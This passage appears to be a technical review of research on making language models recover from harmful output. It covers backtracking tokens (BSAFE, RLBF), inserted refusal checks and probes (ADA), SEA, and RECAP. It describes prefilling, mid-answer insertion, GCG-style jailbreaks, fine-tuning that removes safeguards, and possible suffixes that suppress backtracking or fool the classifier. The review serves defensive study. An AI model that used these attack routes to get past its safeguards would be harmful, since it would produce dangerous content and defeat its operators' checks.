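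Sel and colleagues found almost no change in mathematical ability. The largest change was a drop from 49.8% to 49.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and scores on the easier GSM8K rose slightly. But BSAFE's training data included the training questions from both benchmarks, which could hide a decline. The later RLBF paper suggests there was one. In it, Sel and colleagues compared a model trained on BSAFE's data with an ordinary chat model on requests from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Gemini 2.0 preferred the BSAFE model's answer only 28.2% of the time. They blame the data, which tended to contain generic questions and mediocre answers.

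### Protecting the safeguard during fine-tuning

The BSAFE paper also describes a use for the backtrack tokens after safety training. When a company lets customers fine-tune a model, the fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. Qi and colleagues had proposed limiting how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a response, but that doesn't protect against a harmful prefix.

Sel and colleagues instead keep a frozen copy of the BSAFE model and check how much probability it gives to the backtrack tokens at each position in the customer's data. If the total is above 1%, training preserves the model's tendency to backtrack there and ignores the customer's token. Otherwise, training uses the customer's token as usual.

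They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with BSAFE on 100 harmful examples using each method. Without prefilling, both methods kept the attack success rate on HEx-PHI low, at 5.3% when training protected the opening tokens and 3.3% with the new method. With a harmful prefix, the rate was 80.3% when training protected the opening tokens and 7.7% with the new method. The new method only helps if the company controls the fine-tuning, because people who have downloaded a model can use the ordinary loss.

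### Deleting a stated number of tokens

RLBF does not use copying. When a passage breaks a policy, the model emits a category token for the type of violation, then a token meaning "backtrack by $X$", where $X$ is the number of tokens to delete. It then continues from the last safe point. A program called the output handler removes the $X$ tokens and both special tokens from the text the user receives.

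Everything stays in the model's context, as it does after a reset, so the software does not have to restore an earlier state of the model.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of an old phone, and treat each word as one token. The model writes "Remove the SIM card first. Put the phone in your household rubbish." Phone batteries can catch fire in rubbish lorries, so the model emits a token that marks dangerous content, then "backtrack by 7", and continues with "Take the phone to an electronics recycling point." The handler deletes the seven words of bad advice, so the user receives only the first and last sentences.

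If the software shows the answer as the model writes it, the handler needs a buffer that holds back the most recent tokens. The table traces the example with a buffer of ten tokens.

| The model has just written | Words in the buffer | Words the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the SIM card first." | all 5 | none |
| "Put the phone in your household rubbish." | the last 10 | "Remove the" |
| the category token and "backtrack by 7" | "SIM card first." | "Remove the" |
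| "Take the phone to an electronics recycling point." | the last 10 | "Remove the SIM" |
| the end of the answer | none | the corrected answer |

Sel and colleagues say that a small buffer allows nearly real-time correction. That is true for short violations, but the buffer has to be at least as long as the longest passage the model might delete, or the user will see the beginning of that passage before the model deletes it. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token buffer delays the text by 0.4 seconds and a 200-token buffer by four seconds. Buffering still has a clear advantage over resets, which require the software to hold back the whole answer.

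Removing only the harmful passage also saves computation. Suppose a model writes 800 good tokens and then a 20-token violation, which it replaces with safe text before finishing the answer. A reset wastes 821 tokens, including the reset token. BSAFE wastes 42 (the violation, its copy and two special tokens), and RLBF, which drops the copy, wastes 22. Nearly all of the saving here comes from keeping the good text, and dropping the copy saves little more unless the harmful passages are long.

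Counting also has disadvantages. If the model in the example had emitted "backtrack by 5", the words "Put the" would have stayed in the answer. The command can also only delete from the end of the answer, so a model that notices a violation two paragraphs late has to delete those two paragraphs as well. BSAFE's copy, by contrast, could in principle point to a passage anywhere in the answer.

### Making training data from safe answers

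RLBF begins with SFT on new data called BSAFE+. To create this data, the model to be trained first answers ordinary requests, such as those in chat datasets. Another model then inserts a harmful passage at a random point in each answer.

The inserting model is instructed to continue the answer subtly from where it stops, avoid obvious changes of tone, and introduce the harmful content within about a sentence. A tag marks where the harm starts, because a few harmless words may lead up to it. In one example, an answer praises a vaccine, and the inserted text begins with "There also are" before casting doubt on the vaccine's safety. The number of tokens to delete can include such a lead-in, because the original answer would not make sense with those words left in the middle.

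Because the researchers start with a finished safe answer, they know exactly where the violation begins and how the answer should continue after it. The continuation is also in the model's own words, whereas with BSAFE the model had to learn to imitate Gemma 2 27B as well as to backtrack. When Sel and colleagues repeated the LMSYS comparison with BSAFE+ data, the trained model won 49.4% of the time, practically level with the ordinary chat model.

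The paper's formula for this training seems to contain a mistake. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the parts of the safe answer before and after the insertion, the formula as printed amounts to

$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{category},\, \text{backtrack}_X,\, s_2 \mid x, s_1).$$

The violation is missing from the context. Taken literally, this would train the model to backtrack straight after safe text, and the handler would then delete the last $X$ tokens of $s_1$, which are harmless. Training the behaviour that the paper describes requires

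$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{category},\, \text{backtrack}_X,\, s_2 \mid x, s_1, v).$$

The researchers most likely used this version and left $v$ out of the printed formula. The BSAFE paper's formula also omits the violation from the context, and that omission must be shorthand, because a model cannot copy a passage that is not in its context. Models trained only on BSAFE+ data also do very well when an attacker inserts harmful text, which would be surprising if they had never seen a violation in training. The code would settle the question, but the researchers say in the paper's checklist only that they will consider releasing it.

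### Rewards for correcting a mistake

After SFT, the model is trained on-policy, meaning on answers it generates during training rather than on a fixed set of texts. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each request and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. An additional term in the training objective trains the model to imitate the BSAFE+ examples, which keeps it from forgetting how to backtrack.

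The scores come from a critic, another language model that looks for violations and marks where they are.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| wrote a clean answer and did not backtrack | +1 |
| wrote a violation and did not backtrack | −1 |
| backtracked over text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| deleted a violation and continued safely, coherently and usefully | +1 |
| deleted a violation, but the result was unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |

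These values determine how confident the model should be before it backtracks. Let $p$ be the probability that the passage it has just written is a violation, and assume that corrections always succeed and that the rest of the answer is clean. The expected reward for backtracking is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-0.5) = 1.5p - 0.5,$$

and the expected reward for carrying on is

$$p \times (-1) + (1-p) \times 1 = 1 - 2p.$$

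Backtracking has the higher expected reward when $1.5p - 0.5 > 1 - 2p$, or $p > 3/7$, which is about 43%. The rewards therefore favour backtracking in some cases where it is probably unnecessary. This is reasonable if a needless correction only gives the user a reworded sentence and a missed violation does real harm.

If corrections succeed only a fraction $c$ of the time, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{1.5}{2.3 + 1.2c}.$$

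The threshold for backtracking rises to about 52% when half of the corrections succeed and to 65% when none do. So even a model that can never repair its answers should backtrack when it is fairly sure of a violation, because a failed correction scores −0.2, while the same harm without a backtrack scores −1. This helps a model that is still learning to use the command. But it also means that an answer which deletes one harmful sentence and then adds another is penalized much less than an equally harmful answer with no backtrack, although users would see little difference between the two.

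A successful correction gets the same reward as an answer that was clean from the start. The model therefore has only a slight incentive to avoid violations that it can delete, because corrections sometimes fail. If 95% of them succeed, writing a violation and deleting it has an expected reward of 0.94, compared with 1 for never writing it. Sel and colleagues want to emphasise fixing errors over preventing them, but a model trained this way may depend heavily on the output handler.

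Everything in the table also depends on the critic's judgement. The researchers wrote 100 requests with answers to test it, and the critic was 97.6% to 98.0% accurate across three versions of its instructions. They rated 43 of the violations in these answers as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low. Those add up to 100, so every answer appears to have contained a violation. If so, the test shows that the critic rarely misses a violation, but not how often it objects to harmless text, which matters at least as much for a model that will mostly receive harmless requests.

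The critic has a low threshold for what counts as a violation. In one example from its instructions, it changes "a man who works really hard" to "person" in an answer about leadership. In another, it replaces "She" in a description of a nurse. A developer who disagreed with these standards would need to change the critic and retrain, or turn down the relevant category.

### Results on LMSYS

The main tests used two sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Llama 3. One set of tests used harmful requests from LMSYS. In the other, which the paper calls middle filling, the attacker inserts harmful text partway through an answer that began safely.

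The paper uses another team's method, Circuit Breakers, as a baseline (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*). This method trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful text (the numbers it computes while processing that text) no longer resemble the original ones, while its representations of harmless text stay the same. The changed representations make harmful answers break down.

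| Training | ASR, harmful text inserted mid-answer | ASR, plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Conventional reinforcement learning | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| BSAFE+ | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

When an attacker inserts the harmful text, BSAFE+ alone does as well as RLBF, so the reinforcement learning adds no measurable benefit. This is unsurprising because the BSAFE+ training examples look almost exactly like the attack.

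On plain harmful requests, BSAFE+ roughly halves the ASR of the instruction-tuned models, while RLBF, which uses reinforcement learning, nearly eliminates harmful answers. On these requests, the model has to notice harm that it wrote itself, often from the first sentence on, but the BSAFE+ data contains only violations that another model inserted into good answers. Zhang and colleagues' reset models had a similar weakness after SFT: they often reset after a prefilled opening but almost never after one they wrote themselves. Both results suggest that a model learns to correct its own mistakes mainly by practising on them.

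Sel and colleagues also suggest that "backtrack by $X$" may be easier to learn than copying and replacing. This would explain the gap only if the BSAFE+ models in the comparison still used the old format, and the paper does not make clear whether they did. If they used the new command, both groups had the same signal and the difference must come from the reinforcement learning.

The RLBF paper's results for Circuit Breakers look weak compared with the method's original results. Zou and colleagues reported that it cut the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 12.4% to 1.2% without any attack, and from 84.9% to 3.3% under prefilling. In the RLBF paper, Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers to 20% of plain requests with Circuit Breakers, compared with 27% without it. The two papers used different requests, and a method trained to block dangerous instructions may well fail to block a sexist remark.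 The baseline may also not have had enough tuning. Either way, RLBF's lead over Circuit Breakers on LMSYS may not hold for the severe harms that Circuit Breakers was built to stop.

The paper also breaks down the inserted-text results by category for three of the smaller models. RLBF prevented between 92% and 98% of attacks in every category, with the lowest rates for sexually explicit content and illegal drugs. All 30 rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 tests per category. If so, the categories differ by at most three failures, and their ranking means little. The researchers trained each model only once, because repeating the training would have cost too much, and they give no error bars.

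### Where in the answer backtracking helps

Sel and colleagues also tested how much of RLBF's safety comes from backtracking itself. They blocked the tokens that a trained model uses to signal a backtrack, either throughout the answer or only in the middle of it. The results on the plain LMSYS requests were as follows.

| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 24% |
| RLBF, no backtracking | 18% |
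| RLBF, no backtracking mid-answer | 7% |
| RLBF | 1% |

The figures for the models that also appear in the main comparison match those for Llama 3 1B, so the researchers seem to have run this test only on the smallest model.

Sel and colleagues hypothesise that reinforcement learning also teaches the model to avoid writing violations in the first place. The drop from 24% to 18% supports this somewhat, but is a small part of the total, as one would expect when prevention earns little reward.

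The result for the middle of the answer is harder to reconcile with the case for BSAFE and RLBF. Backtracking lowers the ASR from 18% to 1%. When the model cannot backtrack mid-answer, the ASR still falls to 7%, so only six of the 17 points depend on that ability. The paper does not define the middle, but most of the useful backtracks presumably come near the beginning, where there is little good text to save and a reset would work almost as well.

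This probably reflects the test more than the method. The whole answer to a plainly harmful request tends to be harmful, so the model should backtrack to the start. Precise deletion should matter far more for an offensive comment in a long program. A better test would use harmless requests with long answers and measure how much good text survives. The same experiment on inserted text would also help, since the harm there always begins partway through.

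### The borrowed baseline

RLBF also did well against GCG, which searches automatically for adversarial suffixes, and against changes to the sampling settings. The next table gives the ASR for each method.

| Training | GCG, AdvBench requests | GCG, HEx-PHI requests | Decoding parameters, MaliciousInstruct requests | Decoding parameters, HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 65.6% | 36.5% | 84.3% | 54.9% |
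| Conventional reinforcement learning | 62.6% | 38.3% | 81.8% | 51.7% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10.7% | 13.4% | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| BSAFE+ | 6.6% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| RLBF | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

All four figures for the instruction-tuned model match, to the last digit, those that Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sel and colleagues almost certainly took them from that paper, because each of Qi's figures is an average over three runs of an attack that involves chance, and a new experiment would be very unlikely to reproduce all four. The table in Sel and colleagues' paper does not name a model, and their other tests use only Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

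If the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for the other four rows and ran the attacks in the same way, the borrowed baseline is a fair comparison. If they trained a Gemma 2 or Llama 3 model, the table compares different models, and some of the drop from 65.6% to 4.7% may not come from the training. Models differ a great deal in how well they resist GCG. Zou and colleagues found that it succeeded 88.7% of the time against a chat model from Mistral and 44.5% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both without Circuit Breakers. Differences in the judge, the number of search steps or the safety instructions given to the model could distort the comparison further.

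The comparison between BSAFE+ and RLBF is more reliable if both rows come from the same model, but the gaps are at most 1.9 points. Qi and colleagues' GCG results for their own retrained model had standard deviations of 2.9 and 4.2 points between runs, so gaps this small could easily be noise. The table therefore gives little evidence that reinforcement learning improves on BSAFE+ against these attacks. It also omits Qi and colleagues' retrained model, though that model's results appeared next to the borrowed ones and it would have been a much stronger baseline than an ordinary chat model.

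None of these attacks is designed to stop the model from backtracking. An attacker who knew about RLBF could search for a suffix that also makes the backtrack tokens unlikely, and Zhang and colleagues tried something similar against their reset token. An attack that blocked backtracking altogether would remove most of RLBF's protection on LMSYS.

### Usefulness and over-refusal

Sel and colleagues found that RLBF had practically no effect on two models' scores on the standard benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

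| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, before → after RLBF | 70.6 → 70.7 | 67.4 → 67.3 | 66.4 → 66.3 | 35.4 → 35.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, before → after RLBF | 66.3 → 66.6 | 64.1 → 64.2 | 63.1 → 63.1 | 49.8 → 49.9 |

No score changed by more than 0.3 points. But BSAFE's mathematics scores were just as stable, and judges still preferred the ordinary model's conversational answers by more than two to one. The 49.4% win rate for BSAFE+ is therefore better evidence of usefulness than anything in this table, although it covers only the SFT data, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

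The paper does not test for over-refusal. Mathematical problems and exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so a model could keep all these scores while interrupting many harmless answers about medicine, crime or religion. The 0.5 penalty for needless backtracks should discourage this, as should the critic's instruction to treat refusing a normal question as a fault to correct. Without that instruction, a model could score +1 on every request by refusing, since a refusal contains no violation.

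A false alarm should do less harm to an answer with RLBF than with DeRTa or a reset, because the model loses only a sentence and then continues. A benchmark such as XSTest could measure whether the model continues helpfully or turns cautious after each backtrack, by recording how often it backtracks on harmless questions and how many of those questions it still answers.

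## Triggering refusal partway through an answer without retraining

Retraining a model to recover takes data and computing time, and it can make the model refuse harmless requests. Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025, changes the software that runs the model and leaves its weights alone. At intervals during the answer, the software recreates the conditions under which the model learned to refuse and checks how the model reacts. (A different Zhang team developed the reset token.)

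### The assistant header

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with special tokens marking where each turn begins and ends. Before every answer, the software inserts a fixed sequence of tokens called the assistant header. In Llama 3.1, this header contains the word "assistant" between two markers, followed by a blank line. First-token refusal training therefore teaches the model to refuse immediately after the header.

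*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives some evidence that refusal depends on the template tokens that follow the user's request. When the researchers removed these tokens, every model they tested refused fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

Zhang and colleagues found that the header also works in the middle of an answer. If the software inserts it after hundreds of tokens of harmful text, the model often refuses, as if it were starting a new answer.

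### How the checks work

One version of the method, ADA-RK (for "rethinking"), needs no training at all:

1. The model writes normally until it reaches a checkpoint, for example every 100 tokens.
2. The software makes a temporary copy of the text so far and adds the assistant header to the end of the copy.
3. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
4. If the continuation contains a refusal, the software ends the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the model carries on with the original answer.

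Suppose a model has written 100 tokens of instructions for making a weapon. ADA then inserts the header, the model writes "I cannot help with that", and the answer stops. ADA doesn't delete the earlier text, so a user who watched the answer appear still has those 100 tokens.

The other version, ADA-LP (for "linear probe"), doesn't wait for the model to write a refusal. The model only processes the header, and a simple classifier reads its hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. The researchers read the state at one token of the header, such as the word "assistant" in Llama 3.1 or "model" in Gemma 2, and at one fixed layer for each model. If $h$ is that list of numbers, the classifier computes

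$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If the classifier flags the text, the software stops the answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained only the classifier and left the language model unchanged. They took 20,000 harmless answers and 10,000 harmful ones, cut them to 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave 20 positions in each answer and 600,000 training examples.

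### Recognising harm without acting on it

Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hidden state at the last token the model had written. These did substantially worse than the header classifiers, which were more than 99.5% accurate on new text across all the model families. The header tokens themselves seem to matter, because on Llama 3.1 8B they gave a much clearer signal than a line break inserted at the same place.

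The difference grows as the answer gets longer. Plots of Llama 3.1's hidden states show harmful and harmless examples mixed right after the request. Further into the answer, the states at the header separate into two groups, while those at the last written token become more mixed. This supports the hypothesis that a harmful answer is easier to recognise once it is partly written, but only when the software inserts the header.

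The model may therefore detect the harm while writing the answer but not act on it. However, the header tokens draw on all the text before them, so the model might assess the answer only when it processes the header.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, looked for signs of recognition without inserting a header. They measured how strongly a model's hidden states pointed towards words of refusal, such as "sorry", and words about harm, such as "illegal". Both signals weakened as a harmful opening got longer. By the end of the opening, the refusal signal had fallen to the level found in harmless text, but the harm signal was still above it. Some recognition seems to persist during ordinary writing, though perhaps too weakly for a classifier to detect reliably at the last token.

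*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also reports that when a response is prefilled, models represent the request as harmful just as strongly as requests they refuse. When the researchers stopped the start of the model's continuation from drawing on the prefilled text, the refusal rate rose by 21 percentage points. A base model depended on the prefilled text in the same way, so the harmful opening probably works through the ordinary tendency to continue a text rather than by switching off a safety mechanism.

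### Results after long harmful openings

To get long harmful openings, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to answer dangerous requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers prefilled up to 2,500 tokens of these answers in nine open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. ADA-LP stopped nearly 100% of the answers at every prefill length.

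The table shows the share of harmful answers that each defence stopped on Gemma 2 9B after a 500-token opening. "Deep alignment" is a version of the model trained on Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples. Self-Defense prompts the model to check whether its previous response was harmful. Granite Guardian is a separate safety classifier from IBM.

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
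|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Self-Defense | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| ADA-RK | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| ADA-LP | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

This opening is five times as long as the longest in Qi and colleagues' recipe. The training still helps a great deal, but the model misses around half of the harmful answers. ADA-RK does better without any training, though not as well as Self-Defense, which asks the model about its answer. But Self-Defense failed on reasoning models because they need to write at length before they reach a good verdict.

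ADA-LP's near-perfect score should be read with some caution, because the classifier could have learned to recognise one model's style. The harmful text in its training came from the same kind of jailbroken GPT model as the test openings, while the harmless text came from other sources. Yang and colleagues' tests make style unlikely to be the main explanation. They used the classifier that Zhang and colleagues had released for Llama 3.1 8B, and took their 500-token openings from a Gemma 3 model without safeguards. The attack success rate (ASR) was at most 0.3%, compared with about 90% without a defence.

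Yang and colleagues found that ADA-LP kept the ASR below 9% across four models and three sets of requests. ADA-RK's ASR ranged from 0% on Qwen3.5 4B to 32.7% on one set of requests with Qwen3 8B. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested another classifier that reads the hidden state as the model answers and replaces a flagged answer with a refusal. Its results varied between models, and the test included only 40 prefilling attacks.

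Zhang and colleagues also tried ADA-RK on Claude Sonnet 4. They could not insert the header directly, so they added an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant". With this message, Claude's refusal rate was at least 90% at every length of harmful opening tested, whereas without it the rate fell to between 0% and 15% after long openings.

Some of this effect may come from the interruption rather than the header. A useful control would insert an unrelated word or a line break instead and count refusals. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for the classifier's accuracy, but not for the refusals the model writes.

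### Attacks through the request

For attacks that work through the request, the software checked the answer every 25 tokens. The table shows the average ASR on 50 AdvBench requests across four attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, which also uses a language model to rewrite requests).

| Model | No defence | Deep alignment | Granite Guardian | ADA-RK | ADA-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 12.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
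| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | not tested | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | not tested | 0.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | not tested | 0.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

ADA-RK can only trigger a refusal that the model has already learned, which probably explains why it works well on the Llama models and poorly on Ministral. ADA-LP works on all five models, so even those that rarely refuse seem to represent the harm internally.

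According to the abstract, ADA reduces the average success rate of such attacks to below 3%. ADA-LP's averages over the five models are below 3% on AdvBench but range from 3.5% to 8.0% on JailbreakBench. GCG succeeded against Qwen2.5 in 16% of attempts on AdvBench and 18% on JailbreakBench.

These figures also count an attack as stopped if any check flags the answer, however late. A user could have received hundreds of harmful tokens by then. The researchers did not report an attack designed to evade the check, for example with a suffix that also makes the classifier's output look harmless.

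### False alarms

Zhang and colleagues report very few false alarms from ADA-LP on harmless requests. With Gemma 2 9B, it flagged 0.4% of answers to XSTest, the set of harmless questions with alarming wording, and at most 1.8% on any of seven ordinary benchmarks. On XSTest, ADA-RK flagged 6.2%, Granite Guardian 8.6% and Self-Defense 20.6%.

The model without any defence refused 14.0% of the same XSTest questions. ADA cannot undo those refusals, so its lower figures must count only the answers that its checks flagged. Users would also see the model's own refusals.

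Yang and colleagues found far more false alarms on newer models. The table gives the share of XSTest questions each model refused, as judged by WildGuard (first figure) and DeepSeek-Flash (second figure).

| Model | No defence | ADA-RK | ADA-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% |
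| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |

The judges disagree widely about ADA-LP on Gemma 4, possibly because ADA-LP leaves a half-finished answer when it stops the model, which one judge may count as a refusal and the other as an attempt to help. The mathematics results suggest that ADA-LP did cut some answers short. With ADA-LP, Qwen3.5's score on 100 competition problems fell from 92% to 80%, and Gemma 4's score on 100 school problems fell from 94% to 85%. Llama 3.1's scores didn't change.

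No classifiers had been released for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, so Yang and colleagues trained their own with the official code. The classifier may need more careful tuning for each model than the original results suggest. Yang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, and used a broader list of refusal phrases for ADA-RK on harmless requests than on harmful ones, which would increase its false alarms.

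Their own method, J-Anchor, also works without retraining. It measures the harm and refusal signals at the header before the answer, then strengthens the refusal signal whenever it fades during the answer. After 500-token harmful openings, the attack success rate was at most 2.5% on three models and 11.5% on Qwen3 8B. Refusals on XSTest, as classified by WildGuard, rose by at most 4 points. But on Gemma 4, pushing the hidden states in random directions worked almost as well, so the result on that model is weak evidence that restoring the refusal signal is what matters.

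### Added computation

A separate safety classifier has to read the whole answer. For a 10,000-token answer, Zhang and colleagues measured a delay of nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB of extra memory. ADA-LP reuses the language model's existing computations for the earlier text. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time to generate one token, and uses 2 to 3 MB of memory, regardless of the answer's length. Checking every 25 tokens therefore adds about 4% to the generation time.

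ADA-RK takes more computation because it may generate 20 tokens at each check. This can increase the number of generated tokens by up to 20% with a check every 100 tokens, and by up to 80% with one every 25. Generating the test continuation in parallel with the main answer could reduce the delay, but not the extra computation.

### After further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's ability to refuse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. After 50 updates, the deeply aligned version refused only 10% of the time when given a 100-token harmful opening, down from 90%. Qi and colleagues had much better results with their own training, which survived harmless fine-tuning fairly well, so the drop may depend on the model or the training settings.

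With ADA-LP, the refusal rate was still above 99% after 1,000 updates. When the researchers fine-tuned on harmful answers instead, the rate stayed at about 90% on Gemma 2 and close to 100% on Llama 2.

The results were less favourable for attacks through the request, which the paper does not mention when it claims that success rates stayed low. AutoDAN succeeded against Gemma 2 with ADA-LP 2% of the time before fine-tuning, 34% after 100 updates of harmless fine-tuning, and 50% after 500. Fine-tuning may have changed the hidden states too much for a classifier trained on the original model. But the test counts every unflagged answer as a successful attack, so some of those answers may have been harmless.

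### What the operator must control

Like resets, ADA only works if the operator controls the software that generates the answers. ADA-LP also needs access to hidden states, which companies don't usually give to outside customers. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for models that run on an operator's own servers. They suggest that an AI agent could also run the check just before it takes an action, while there is still time to prevent the harm.

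### Adjusting the whole answer at once

In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025; not the Yuan team behind DeRTa) present Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA). The method starts with a complete draft and revises all of its positions together, so safety doesn't depend on the model refusing at any particular token.

For each position in the draft, the software keeps the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single chosen token. It can then adjust these scores gradually to increase

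$$E(x,y) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\, r(x,y).$$

Here $y$ stands for the scores at all positions, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for the answer, which helps to keep the text fluent. A separate reward model gives the whole answer a score $r$ for quality and safety, and $\alpha$ sets how much that score counts. Each step changes the draft as follows:

$$y^{(n+1)} = y^{(n)} + \eta\,\nabla_y E(x,y^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}.$$

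The gradient $\nabla_y E$ gives the direction in which $E$ rises fastest, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\epsilon$ is random noise that helps the search explore. The paper prints a minus sign before $\eta$, presumably by mistake, since with this definition of $E$ a minus sign would make the answer worse. After the last step, the software turns the scores into text, and the language model rewrites it to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

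Because the reward depends on the whole answer, predictions change at every position. In one example, the KL divergence between the original and revised predictions was about 5 across most of the answer and close to 8 near the end. In shallow safety alignment, by contrast, the divergence is concentrated at the start of the answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested SEA under prefilling with 50 AdvBench requests, two 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, and openings of up to about seven tokens. On the safety-trained model, the ASR was 0% at every length, but with only 50 requests, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The openings were also much shorter than the 2,500 tokens used to test ADA. The baseline was best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its ASR rose with the length of the opening because all its candidates continue from the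 same harmful start.

The final rewrite could explain part of SEA's success. It gives the draft back to the model as a new request, so a safety-trained model has another chance to refuse at the start of an answer. In tests without prefilling, the 1-billion-parameter model without safety training gave harmful answers 66.0% of the time. SEA with a single draft reduced this to 13.7%. Without the reward model, the rate still fell to 31.2%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the reward. Measuring the harm before and after the rewrite would show how much the rewrite contributes.

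SEA is also slow. Using four drafts, an 8-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, it took an average of 5.8 seconds per answer with 10 steps and 9.2 seconds with 50. The user sees nothing until SEA finishes revising, whereas ADA can check an answer while the software displays it.

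## Recovery from unsafe reasoning in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. In it, the model plans, tries ideas and checks them, and models trained this way often catch their own mistakes in mathematics. Because the reasoning comes first, a harmful start can occur there. If the model backtracks before the answer begins, and the software hides the reasoning, the user gets an ordinary refusal and the software has nothing to delete.

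These models also seem to become less safe during reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models become less safe only when they reason before answering.

### How closely models follow supplied reasoning

Prefilling works on reasoning much as it does on answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about a harmful request and made other models continue from there. They used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. Most of the models were "distilled" ones, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The table shows the share of safe answers, which is 100% minus the ASR.

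| Model | No supplied reasoning | Reasoning from the least safe model | Reasoning from the safest DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model lost the most, 37 points, so being larger did not protect it. Qwen3 4B got worse even when it continued reasoning from the safest DeepSeek model, which was itself much less safe than Qwen3 4B. The models tended to take on the quality of whatever text they were continuing. In mathematics too, weak reasoning lowered the 32B model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 89.8% to 82.8%. This looks like the same tendency to continue in a given direction that makes prefilled answers dangerous.

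### RECAP: practice on supplied bad reasoning

Peng and colleagues' remedy, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning. For half of the safety-related training prompts, it supplies the first part of the model's reasoning, up to 500 words that lead towards complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one that sounds dangerous. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and the answer. The reward depends only on the answer, so the model gets little reward for following the supplied text.

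The researchers prepared these texts before training and never changed them. For each harmful request, DeepSeek Qwen 7B generated five pieces of reasoning, and the researchers kept one that Llama Guard rated unsafe, or the one that looked least safe if none qualified. For harmless requests, they used a copy of the same model fine-tuned to refuse too much.

The training algorithm, DAPO, is a variant of the GRPO algorithm that RLBF used. It samples 16 answers to each prompt, and the update for an answer with reward $R_i$ depends on

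$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_{16})}.$$

A group in which every answer gets the same reward has no better or worse answers to learn from, and DAPO discards it.

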